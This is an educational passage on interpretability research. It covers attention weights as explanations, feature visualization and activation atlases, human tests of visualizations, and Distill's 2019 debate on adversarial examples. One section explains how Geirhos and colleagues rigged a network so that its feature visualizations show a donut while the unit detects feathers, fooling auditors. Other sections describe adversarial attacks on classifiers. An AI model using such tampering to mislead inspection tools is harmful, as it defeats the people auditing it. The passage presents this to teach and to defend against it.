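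The fourth test partly supports both sides. Models with the same predictions and clearly different weights do exist, and on the short film reviews the weights could change almost without limit while the predictions stayed the same. On the anemia task the altered weights were also as useful to the simpler network as the originals (0.932 against 0.931), which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to a few telltale words that any good weighting has to include. The third test shows that the weights carry information about which words matter for the task, but it is weaker support for attention than it first seems, because a second network's success with the weights doesn't show that the first network relied on those words.

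### A weight is half of the product

In a transformer, each token contributes its attention weight times its transformed value vector, so a long line in an attention diagram can go with a tiny contribution, whether or not alternative weights exist. For example, a weight of 0.844 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.084, while a weight of 0.114 on a vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.228. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) therefore proposed measuring ‖αf(x)‖, the length of the weighted vector after all the head's matrices have acted on it.

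This changed the interpretation of a well-known puzzle about BERT. Many of its heads put very large weights on commas, full stops and the special token that separates two passages, yet earlier work had found that changing the separator's weights made little difference to BERT's predictions. On 992 passages from Wikipedia, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's vectors tended to be short exactly where its weights were large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the two mostly cancelled out. A head's weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to move still has to put its weight somewhere, and it seems to use the separator for this. A diagram that shows only the weights can therefore make the separator look like the head's most important connection when it contributes almost nothing.

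They also found that common words have shorter vectors than rare ones, while the weights show almost no such pattern. In a German-to-English translation model, the lengths matched corresponding words more accurately than the weights did. Length is still only a partial fix, because it measures how much a head adds, and later layers may not use that contribution or may cancel it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) explains how attention patterns can mislead when layers are stacked.

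### Plausible to a person, faithful to the model

Some of the 2019 disagreement was about the meaning of "explanation". An explanation is plausible if it convinces a person, and faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at its output. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) points out that an explanation can have either quality without the other. In the film review above, highlighting "waste" is plausible and highlighting "was" is not, but the model gave the same output with both.

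If an explanation only has to be plausible, the alternative weights are no objection, because people often accept more than one account of a decision. Jain and Wallace did not ask anyone to judge the highlights. Wiegreffe and Pinter did not either, so their defence of attention as a plausible rationale rests on earlier studies with human judges. Plausibility is also less useful for finding faults. Someone checking a medical classifier needs to know if its process is unreliable, and a convincing highlight gives them a reason to trust it anyway.

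Under the second sense, the strong claim that the weight on a word measures its responsibility for the output fails for recurrent classifiers. A weaker claim survives, since in Serrano and Smith's tests a highly weighted item usually mattered more than a random one. Attention weights are a better guide to a word's importance when the model hasn't mixed information between words beforehand. It was never in doubt that the weights give the exact proportions in which one head mixed its value vectors, because that is how the formula uses them. But a diagram that shows those proportions accurately can still be a poor guide to the model as a whole.

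The dispute over the correlation evidence is harder to settle. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients are not the truth about a model, and *Order in the Court* (2021) reports that methods for scoring the importance of inputs often disagree with one another, so a low correlation with one of them proves little. In the original BiLSTMs, however, gradients and word deletion agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey and Vashisht, 2022) avoids this problem by studying tasks in which only one segment of the input determines the answer. It shows that training can produce accurate models whose attention is not interpretable, and that methods which push the weights onto fewer segments help. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), which reviews the replies to both 2019 papers, cites an overview arguing that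 attention's value as an explanation depends heavily on the task.

### The question in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still treats the question as open, but tests it mostly by intervening on models. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes the value of attention weights as evidence of how a model works as contested, and notes that earlier studies mostly covered classifiers. The paper tests text-generating language models, from GPT-2 to versions of LLaMA 3.2. It first confirms that an intervention has moved 16% to 24% of the attention, then checks whether behaviour changes in the predicted direction. Without the first step, an unchanged output could mean only that the intervention had failed.

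*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), whose attribution graphs are a different method from Anthropic's, tests its explanations by deleting the sentences they rate highly. If the explanations are faithful, the model's original output should become less probable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful explanation. Its scores must predict the effects of a stated set of interventions within a stated tolerance, and the interventions must put the model only in states that its training covered. The second condition is close to Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint about weights that the network would never produce. It also counts against careless deletion tests, because a text with words missing may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

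### Using a diagram in class

A teacher can keep the diagrams and change what students conclude from them, most easily by rewording the caption. "How much this head takes from each position" is accurate, while "what the model looks at" assumes the disputed inference. It also helps to show several heads, explain how the one on the slide was chosen, and put the lengths of the weighted vectors beside the weights.

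Alammar's sentence makes a good exercise because students can check the translation. In French, "animal" is masculine and "rue" (street) is feminine, so "it" becomes "il" or "elle" depending on which noun it refers to. Students can find a head that links "it" to "animal", predict what will happen if they set that weight to zero and rescale the others, and then run the model to see whether the pronoun changes. If it does, they have some evidence that the link matters. If it doesn't, other heads may carry the same information, so students would have to remove those heads' links to "animal" too before ruling out attention to "animal" as the cause. Changing "tired" to "wide" makes "it" mean the street, which shows whether the head follows the meaning or just tends to link pronouns to the first noun.

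The dispute can also be taught directly. A course page on the University of British Columbia's UBC Wiki describes Jain and Wallace's two conditions and the tests they used for each. Students who have worked through the toy review can predict the results of those tests for models with and without an encoder before reading what the researchers found.

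## Feature visualization and The Building Blocks of Interpretability, 2017 to 2019

An attention diagram shows where a head takes information from, but not what the information is. For image networks, feature visualization addresses this second question by optimizing an image to strongly activate a chosen part of the network. Between 2017 and 2019, Distill published three articles that taught the method and built on it. From 2020, a group based mainly in Tübingen tested whether the pictures help people predict what a network does, and found less benefit than the articles suggest.

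All three articles use InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and won the ImageNet classification contest in 2014. Its main layers are named mixed3a (early) through mixed5b (just before the logits).

### Growing an image from noise

Training keeps the images fixed and changes the weights. Feature visualization keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert explain the procedure in *Feature Visualization*:

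1. Choose a target, such as a neuron, a channel, a whole layer or an output class.
2. Start from an image of random noise.
3. Run the image through the network and compute the gradient of the target's activation with respect to every pixel.
4. Move each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and go back to step 3.

For channel z of layer n, the goal is to find the image I* = argmax_I Σ_{x,y} layer_n[x, y, z](I), which has the largest total activation of that channel over all positions.

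Neuron A from the two-pixel network, which computes left − right, is a simple example of these steps. If the pixels start at 0.5 and 0.4, the activation is 0.1. The gradient is +1 for the left pixel and −1 for the right one. With a step size of 0.1, the pixels move to 0.6 and 0.3, and after five steps they reach their limits of 1 and 0. The result is a picture of the edge that A detects, obtained without reading A's weights.

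To visualize a whole layer, the method maximizes the sum of its squared activations, the objective used for Google's DeepDream images. To visualize an output class, it can maximize either the class's logit or its probability. Often the easiest way to raise the probability is to lower the other logits, so the image may show little of the class itself. For example, lowering the "flat" logit made "edge" more probable. Olah and his co-authors got better images by maximizing the logit, although they allow that softmax may simply be harder to optimize through.

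One could instead search the training photographs for those that activate the target most. But photographs of skis, for example, nearly always contain snow, so they may not show whether a neuron responds to the skis or the snow. An image grown from noise need not include snow if skis are enough to activate the neuron. This is the article's main argument for optimization, and the later experiments tested it directly.

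### Why the first attempt fails

Without further constraints, the image fills with fine, regular patterns that activate the target strongly but look like noise to a person. They resemble adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly to make a classifier go wrong. Olah and his co-authors do not fully understand why the patterns form, but they think layers that skip positions play an important part. If a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, every second pixel falls inside two windows and the rest inside one. The gradient therefore changes some pixels more than their neighbours, in a checkerboard pattern.

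A four-pixel example shows how two common remedies work. Suppose a unit adds the ReLU outputs of two detectors, one with weights (1, −1, 1, −1) for fine stripes and one with weights (1, 1, −1, −1) for a broad edge. Three different images give the unit the same activation of 2, so plain gradient ascent does not favor the edge over the stripes.

| Image | Activation | Penalty | Activation − 0.5 × penalty | Mean activation when shifted by −1, 0 and 1 |
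|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Edge (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Ramp (1, 0.67, 0.33, 0) | 2 | 0.33 | 1.83 | 1.56 |

A frequency penalty subtracts a multiple of a measure of fine detail, here the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. It rules out the stripes, but it also penalizes the sharp edge more than the ramp, which is a blurred edge. In real images, the penalty likewise discourages genuine edges along with the noise.

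Transformation robustness means randomly shifting, rotating or scaling the image before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after small changes keep growing. In the last column, each row's pattern continues beyond the four pixels the unit receives. Shifting the image by one pixel reduces the stripes' activation to zero but doesn't change the edge's.

A stronger remedy is to search only among images that can be produced by a second network that has learned what photographs look like. This gives the most realistic visualizations, but it may be unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the second one.

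The largest technical contribution of "Feature Visualization", by its own account, is a change of coordinates. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, called its Fourier representation, from broad waves that change slowly across the picture to fine ones that flip from pixel to pixel. In photographs the broad waves are much stronger than the fine ones, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. The method therefore stores each wave as s × z, where the scale s is larger for broad waves, and does gradient ascent on z. The gradient is multiplied by s when it passes from the picture to z, and the change in z is multiplied by s again when it goes back into the picture, so a step changes the picture in proportion to s². If s is 1 divided by the frequency, a wave eight times as fine grows 64 times as slowly under plain gradient ascent. The method treats colours similarly, because the red,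 green and blue values of a photograph also tend to rise and fall together.

The new coordinates affect which maximum the optimization reaches and how fast, but they don't move the maxima. Olah and his co-authors could not tell whether the improvement comes only from speed. For most of their figures, they combined the new coordinates with random transformations. They ran 2,560 optimization steps, and before each step they jittered the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and jittered it again by up to 8 pixels.

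### Several pictures of one unit

A single image can show only one kind of thing that activates a unit. The method finds several by optimizing a batch of images together, with an added term that rewards differences among them. For each image a, it computes a matrix G_a with one entry for every pair of channels, G_ij = Σ_{x,y} layer_n[x, y, i] · layer_n[x, y, j]. An entry is large if the two channels fire in the same places, regardless of where those places are, so the matrix describes texture and style rather than layout. The diversity term is −Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} cos(G_a, G_b), where the cosine is 1 for proportional matrices and falls as they diverge.

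For one unit in mixed4a, the ordinary method gave a picture with two eyes and downward curves, as if the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some pictures had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit mostly responds to fur. Photographs from the data set broadly supported this, including one of a spoon that resembled dog fur in colour and texture. Another unit responded to several kinds of ball, and a third to cats, foxes and cars, a mixture of the kind that the later Circuits thread examines. The diversity term can also mislead, because it sometimes adds unrelated details, such as eyes, to make the pictures differ.

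The mixed unit raised doubts about whether single neurons are the right thing to study. Olah and his co-authors also visualized combinations of neurons, called directions. Adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron produced a black and white mosaic. Random directions often seemed interpretable too, but at a lower rate than single neurons.

### One photograph through the interface

Feature visualization shows what activates a unit, but not whether the unit mattered for a particular answer. Attribution methods estimate this, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) combines the two in one interface. Its main example is a photograph that InceptionV1 classifies as a Labrador retriever.

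A layer's activations for this photograph form a block of numbers, with two dimensions for position in the picture and one for the channel. The raw values at any one position are just a list of entries such as "channel 12: 4.1". The interface replaces each channel number with that channel's feature visualization and sorts the list by activation. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calls this a semantic dictionary. For the Labrador, the icons include what look like floppy ears, a dog's snout and fur. The paper uses pictures instead of words because words lose detail. For example, InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors, which appear to differ in how long or droopy the ears are and in what surrounds them.

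The interface can also make a single picture representing all the activations at a position. It arranges these pictures in a grid and sizes each cell by the strength of its activations. The grid shows what the network detected across the photograph, with edges in early layers and shapes and parts of the animal in later ones.

The next step is to connect these detections to the answer. The authors estimate a neuron's effect on a logit as its activation times the gradient of the logit with respect to that activation. In the two-pixel network this is exact, since neuron A's activation of 0.8 times its weight of 2 is the whole "edge" logit of 1.6. Between an early layer and the output it is an approximation. Here is a made-up version of the Labrador with two positions and two channels, where the gradient is 0.5 for the ear channel and 0.2 for the fur channel:

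| | Floppy-ear channel | Fur channel | Total for the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position on the ear | 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 | 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Position on the back | 0 × 0.5 = 0 | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total for the channel | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.8 |

Spatial attribution gives the right-hand column, which shows that the ear mattered most for "Labrador retriever" but not which detector was responsible. Channel attribution gives the bottom row, which shows which detector was responsible but not where in the image. The interface recovers some of the missing detail. Hovering over a position shows which classes it supports, and hovering over a channel's icon shows a heatmap of where in the photograph that channel fired. Clicking on the icon shows which channels in earlier layers contributed to it. The article's opening figure uses channel attribution to compare two possible classes for an image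 and shows which detectors favour each.

Hundreds of channels are still too many to read, so "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" groups them with non-negative matrix factorization. The method flattens the block into a table with one row per position and one column per channel, then approximates it as the product of two smaller tables with no negative numbers. One records how strongly each group is present at each position, and the other records which channels make up each group. A layer with 14 × 14 positions and 512 channels has 100,352 activations, while six groups need only 6 × (196 + 512) = 4,248 numbers. The reader sees a picture for each group and the region of the photograph where it is present. Each factorization fits only one image, so a group found in the Labrador photograph can't be reused for another.

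*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* ends with two doubts about its interface. A neuron might not mean the same thing in every image, and attribution methods might be unreliable because a network's output can depend on combinations of inputs. The authors thought many of InceptionV1's neurons did have consistent meanings, and they trusted attribution most between adjacent layers, where the mapping is nearly linear. They did not test whether the interface led readers to correct conclusions.

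### Activation atlases

The Labrador interface explains one image at a time. Carter, Armstrong, Schubert and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, wanted an overview of everything a layer commonly represents. Single channels would not provide it, they argued, because neurons rarely work alone. They compared channels to letters, which tell a reader much less about English than the words they form. An atlas shows the combinations that occur in practice, and they built it in four steps:

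1. They ran one million ImageNet photographs through the network and kept the activation vector at one random position from each.
2. They used UMAP, an algorithm similar to t-SNE, to place the million vectors on a flat map so that similar ones lie close together.
3. They laid a grid over the map and averaged the vectors within each cell.
4. They made a picture for each average and labelled it with the class that it supports most, according to the same attribution method.

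Carter and colleagues changed the objective slightly for their pictures. Ordinary feature visualization of a direction v maximizes the dot product h · v, where h is the activation vector that the image produces. A large h can score well on this measure even if it points only partly towards v. With v = (1, 0), the vector (3, 3) scores 3, while (2.5, 0) scores only 2.5 even though it points exactly along v. They therefore multiplied the dot product by the nth power of the cosine between the two vectors, which gives (h · v)^(n+1) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)^n. With n = 2, (3, 3) scores 1.5 and (2.5, 0) still scores 2.5.

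In the atlas of mixed4c, a middle layer, animal heads lie in one corner, followed below by fur, legs, bare ground, beaches and open water. The atlases also show how later layers combine earlier features. In mixed4d, the activations that support "fireboat" form separate clusters for windows, cranes and water. "Sand" and "water" are separate in mixed4c and merge into a single "sandbar" picture by mixed5b.

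Carter and colleagues used the atlas to find a mistake in the network. When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", they saw a picture on the shark side that seemed to combine a shark's white teeth and pink mouth with the red stitching of a baseball. They pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's answer changed to "great white shark". They then tested ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs of the relevant class. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about 2 of every 5 photographs, or 1 in 2 when the researchers also chose the best patch size and corner. To make sure the patches weren't just covering up evidence, the researchers compared them with patches of random noise.

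This is better evidence than an attractive picture, because the prediction came from the visualization and could have been wrong. The evidence is limited, though, because the article uses hand-picked comparisons and tests the patches on one model, with images from that model's training set. An atlas also has the same problems as a t-SNE plot. Its layout depends on the UMAP settings and the grid size, and a path across the map, such as the one from a single person to a crowd, may not correspond to a smooth path in the original space.

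### What made them good first texts

A newcomer can learn something from these articles before understanding any of the mathematics, because the main results are pictures of recognizable things. The pictures also form a progression from layer to layer, which Google's announcement, itself titled *Feature Visualization*, summed up as edges, textures, patterns and parts of objects.

Readers can also check and extend the articles. An appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows every channel of the network, including those that show nothing recognizable. Google released Lucid, the library behind the figures, with notebooks that run in the browser. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) announced the release in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* and invited readers to try the notebooks, which required no software installation. A student could change a channel number and get a picture that no article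 had discussed. The figures are licensed for reuse, and Molnar's textbook chapter *Learned Features* reproduces the sequence in which an image grows from noise.

Olah and colleagues used InceptionV1 because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, though they could not explain why. They said so in the article, but a reader who sees only this network could easily conclude that all networks are this easy to interpret.

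### Can people predict activations from the pictures?

If a visualization explains a unit, someone who has studied the visualization should be able to predict what will activate the unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. In each trial, a participant saw reference images for one channel, some that activated it strongly and some that activated it least. The participant was then asked which of two new photographs activated the channel strongly. The reference images were either visualizations made with the Distill method or photographs from ImageNet.

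In the first experiment, with ten participants, people chose correctly 82% of the time with the visualizations and 92% with the photographs. Guessing would give 50%, and people did little better than guessing without reference images. Participants were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with visualizations. A second experiment, with 23 participants, found no significant difference between people who knew about convolutional networks and people who didn't. With one reference image, accuracy was about 65% for a visualization and 73% for a photograph. Accuracy was only slightly higher for channels that Olah and his co-authors had singled out as interpretable than for random ones, and the difference wasn't significant, so cherry-picked examples do not seem to be the main problem.

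The photographs may have had an advantage, since people could match them to other photographs by general likeness without understanding the channel. Borowski and colleagues replied to this objection that an explanation is supposed to cover how a network handles natural images, and that advocates of optimization had claimed the method could show more precisely what a unit responds to.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made simple matching harder in their next experiment, reported in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square in a different place, filled with the average colour of the pixels it hid. One square lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose which copy activated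 the unit more. If visualizations let people distinguish the causes of an activation from things that merely occur alongside them, they should help most on this task.

Online participants who saw visualizations chose correctly about 67% of the time, compared with 66% to 67% for those who saw photographs or the other alternatives and 60% for those who saw no reference images. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered gave 63%. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the participants, which suggests that participants' carelessness does not explain the low scores. The task may understate what people know about a unit, because the square has a fixed size and shape and can't cover exactly the part that matters. But this would affect every type of reference image, and the visualizations still had no advantage over photographs.

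The results might have been specific to InceptionV1, so Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first kind of test on nine networks with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. They collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people. Photographs helped people more than visualizations did in every network where the two could be compared, and no newer network was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. People scored about 80% with photographs, but far less when the researchers made the task harder. Visualizations worked noticeably better for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary one, which fits the idea that the fine patterns are related to such examples. Photographs were still much more helpful for the resistant version.

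### Networks that show a false picture

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether a visualization can be wrong about a unit altogether. They built a network in which one unit responds to feathers in photographs, but feature visualization of the unit produces a donut. This works because an image grown from noise never looks like a photograph, so a small added classifier can tell the two apart. Let F be the existing feather unit, D the existing donut unit, and E the classifier's output, which is 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. With a large constant k, the added units compute:

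- B = ReLU(D − kE)
- C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))
- A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and A equals F. During feature visualization, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D, and following the gradient produces a picture of a donut. Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 a circuit like this. They could scramble the visualizations of the whole layer, or make them show the Mona Lisa, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a second method, they made 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly the same picture without changing the network's accuracy.

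Someone would have to tamper with a network to do this, so it matters mainly to an auditor who receives a model from someone with something to hide. For ordinary networks, Geirhos and colleagues proposed a different check. If a visualization of a class shows how the network handles photographs of that class, the two should activate similar units. They compared activations layer by layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. In an unaltered InceptionV1, the visualizations scored near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In many of the earlier layers, photographs of cats were about as similar to photographs of pizza as to a visualization made for "cat". The test covers only visualizations of the final layer, the furthest from the pixels, so it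 does not show that a picture of a curve detector in an early layer is equally inaccurate.

They also proved a general limit. An ideal feature visualization gives the images with the highest and lowest activation, and the activation for each. Two units can agree on all four and differ everywhere else. For example, both may respond most to the same picture of a dog and least to the same grey square, while one responds to nearly all other dogs and the other to none. Without strong knowledge about the unit, no way of reading the visualization guarantees a better prediction than a guess halfway between the extremes. The proof covers neural networks in general, including trained ones, but it only rules out guarantees, and units in a real network may be easier to predict than the worst case. Borowski's participants reached 82% accuracy with the pictures alone. This suggests that the pictures are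 informative, but nobody can tell from a picture alone whether it is misleading.

Geirhos and colleagues still recommend the method for forming hypotheses, but not for confirming them, and always together with other evidence such as photographs from the data set. *Feature Visualization* had also said that the method alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding, and it used photographs to check its account of the fur detector. Other researchers have tried to make better pictures. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) proposed a method called MACO and tested it with a version of the occlusion task on 191 participants, some of whom saw the Distill visualizations for comparison.

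### What to add in class

Students can run the prediction test themselves. Each student gets a random channel, writes a one-line description of it from its visualizations alone, and uses the description to rank ten photographs by how strongly they will activate the channel. The photographs should include some with moderate activations, since the visualizations show only the extremes. A second group does the same, but writes its descriptions from the photographs that activate each channel most, and the class compares both groups' rankings with the real activations. For a harder second round, students can cover part of a photograph and predict how the activation will change.

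Switching off the random transformations and going back to ordinary pixel coordinates is also worth ten minutes, because it shows how much a picture's appearance depends on the researchers' choices. Teachers should try the original notebooks before using them, as they date from 2018.

The donut unit makes a good final problem for students who have followed the three equations. They can work out that the photographs that activate the unit most would reveal the manipulation, because they show feathers while the visualization shows a donut. Geirhos and colleagues add that a determined adversary can also manipulate which photographs these are, so agreement between the two kinds of image is reassuring only if nobody had a reason to tamper with the network.

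## Distill's published discussion of a disputed paper, 2019

In August 2019, Distill published a debate about the cause of adversarial examples, which are slightly altered images that make a classifier go wrong. Six researchers commented on a recent paper, most of them with new experiments, and its authors answered each comment.

### Images altered to mislead

An attacker uses the gradient to find the alteration, as in feature visualization, but starts from a photograph instead of noise. Each step of this procedure, called projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the pixels to make a chosen wrong class more probable, then pulls the image back if it has moved further from the original than a fixed limit.

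The changes are tiny, but a network adds up thousands of them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a data set of small colour images in ten classes, each made up of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. They limited the length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of its squares) to 0.5. Spread evenly, that is about 0.009 per number, or roughly 2 of the 255 brightness steps on a screen. If a neuron had a weight of 0.05 or −0.05 on every number, and each number moved by 0.009, up or down to match the sign of its weight, the neuron's sum would rise by about 1.4.

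Much earlier work treated adversarial examples as faults of the network, caused for instance by overfitting (learning accidents of the training set). Ilyas and his co-authors at MIT traced them to the data instead. They use "feature" more broadly than most interpretability researchers, for any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a score for furriness. If the two classes are y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful when the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robust when that average stays above zero even after an attacker changes every image, within the limit, to make the average as low as possible. They claim that photographs contain many useful features that are not robust, that training rewards networks for relying on them, and that attackers flip them.

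### Training on the wrong labels

Their main experiment had five steps:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. They gave each training image a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class to the next one in the list, so that all cats get the target "deer".
3. They altered each image with PGD so that the classifier gave the target class.
4. They replaced the image's label with the target. A picture that still looked like a cat now had the label "deer".
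5. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and labels, and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

They repeated this on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects.

| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
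| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new network classified 43.7% of clean images correctly, whereas random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10%. A person who learned the classes from the third training set would do worse than guessing, since every cat in it was labelled "deer". Nothing visible to a person in that set connected the label "deer" with real deer, so the alterations must have contained something that photographs of deer also contain. If the alterations had exploited only an accident of the first network, the new one should have learned nothing useful from them.

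In a second experiment, the researchers tried to remove the non-robust features. They started from a network that had gone through adversarial training, or training on attacked images. For each photograph, they built a new image that produced nearly the same activations in that network's second-to-last layer. Ordinary training on the new images gave a network that got 85.4% of clean images right, and 48.2% under attack with a limit of 0.25. Ordinary training on the original images gave 95.3% and 4.5%, and adversarial training gave 90.8% and 82.5%.

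Ilyas and his co-authors also concluded that if a network relies on patterns people can't perceive, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. Methods that push explanations towards natural-looking pictures would then hide part of what the network uses, and the paper lists Distill's own *Feature Visualization* as an example of this approach.

### How the exchange worked

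The paper appeared on 6 May 2019, and reading groups soon discussed it. VanHoudnos presented it that June at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (*Journal Club Discussion*, 2019). Distill published its discussion on 6 August.

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) describes how the discussion came about. Ferenc Huszár, a researcher who discussed papers on his blog, suggested the format. The editors hoped that an organised forum would encourage more people to spend time on other researchers' work. Some commenters were already investigating the results, and the editors approached others for their expertise. Olah edited the comments and ran the exchange. The article mentions no anonymous referees, but the paper's authors could respond to each comment before the final version was published. Their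 reply appears below each comment, usually as a short summary followed by a longer answer. They also collected the replies on a separate page, *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), which lists two claims they had not meant to make.

Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran had both been sceptical, but each independently rebuilt the relabelling experiment and got it to work. No commenter reported a failed replication, which is meaningful in a field where researchers can easily mistake a weak attack for a strong defence. The paper's code, models and data were public, which made replication easier.

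### Four comments that tested the explanation

Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks argued that the paper described one case of a familiar problem, in which networks rely on superficial patterns and fail when those patterns change. They cited networks that reach 50% accuracy on ImageNet photographs filtered to keep only the finest detail, which look plain grey to a person. They also warned that resistance to tiny changes is a narrow kind of robustness, since adversarial training had cut accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. The comment made the paper's claim look less novel but did not contradict it, and the authors took the grey images as further support. They also agreed that robustness should cover more than tiny changes.

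Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested another explanation of the main result, that the alterations might carry faint traces of ordinary, robust features of the target class. The authors' reply illustrates this with a score that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attacker can change by at most 0.1. If the labels are random (+1 for "cat", −1 for "dog"), the average of score × label is 0 before the attack and 0.1 after it, so a network could learn a little from the score. If every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", the average rises only from −1 to −0.9, so the score still points to the opposite of the assigned label.

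Goh trained a linear classifier on the altered images using only ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images with random targets and 6.81%, which is below chance, with the fixed rule. He compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that is the paper's figure for Restricted ImageNet, and the CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%. Leakage may therefore explain a larger share of the accuracy than his comment suggests, and 23.5% is only a lower bound on its contribution. His comment weakens the random-target result as evidence but not the fixed-rule result.

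Goh's other comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), looked for such features in linear models that separate trucks from frogs. He could build one by adding up many weak, brittle features, which is close to what the paper's authors had in mind. He could also build one by contaminating a robust feature with one unrelated to the label. Suppose a score r is +1 for trucks and −1 for frogs, and an attacker can move it by 0.1, while a score n is unrelated to the label and can move by 3. If trucks are labeled +1 and frogs −1, the product of r + n and the label averages 1, but an attack can lower that average to 1 − 3.1 = −2.1. By the paper's definition, r + n is useful and non-robust, although its useful part is robust. The authors conceded this weakness in their definition but replied that contamination could not explain their experimental result. An attack on r + n would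 change mostly n, so a network trained with the fixed rule would learn r with the wrong label. The objection therefore left their experimental claim intact.

Nakano (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, followed up a side observation that VGG, an older network, had learned unusually little from the disputed paper's relabelled images. Style transfer repaints a photograph in the manner of a painting by matching activations in a trained classifier. It works well with VGG but badly with the newer ResNet, unless one adds tricks used in feature visualization. When Nakano used an adversarially trained ResNet instead, the pictures improved drastically. But VGG is only slightly more robust than an ordinary ResNet, so he left its success unexplained. The authors ran new experiments in reply and found that VGG's first layers are almost as robust as those of the adversarially trained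 ResNet. *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer* later attributed ResNet's poor results to its residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so robustness may not be the main reason for the difference.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, asked whether every adversarial example has to use useful features. Those made with ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD) probably do. An attacker can make a network label a photograph of a dog "plane" by turning the image slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. Other networks trained on the same photographs will also have linked blue with planes, so the altered image will tend to mislead them too.

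Nakkiran wanted alterations that mislead one network and no other. He trained a target network f, and ten more networks f₁ to f₁₀ with the same design and data but different random starting weights. He then searched for an altered image x that minimizes

L(f, x, target class) + average over i of L(f_i, x, true class),

where L is the loss. The first term is low when f gives the wrong answer, and the second is low when the other ten still give the right one. Turning the dog bluer would lower the first term but raise the second, so the search has to find a quirk of f instead. Nakkiran tested the results on a freshly trained network that had played no part in the search, then repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule.

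| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's method |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images that mislead the target network | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Altered images that also mislead a fresh network | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| After training on the relabelled images: clean images given the correct class | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| After training on the relabelled images: clean images given the next class | 27.3% | 70.8% |

The network trained on Nakkiran's images learned to call cats "deer", as a person would have. The alterations taught it almost nothing about real photographs, and in that sense they were bugs. The pattern was the same when he capped the change to each pixel instead of the total change. He got 33.2% for ordinary PGD, against the paper's 43.7%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because he used a smaller network and a limit five times as large.

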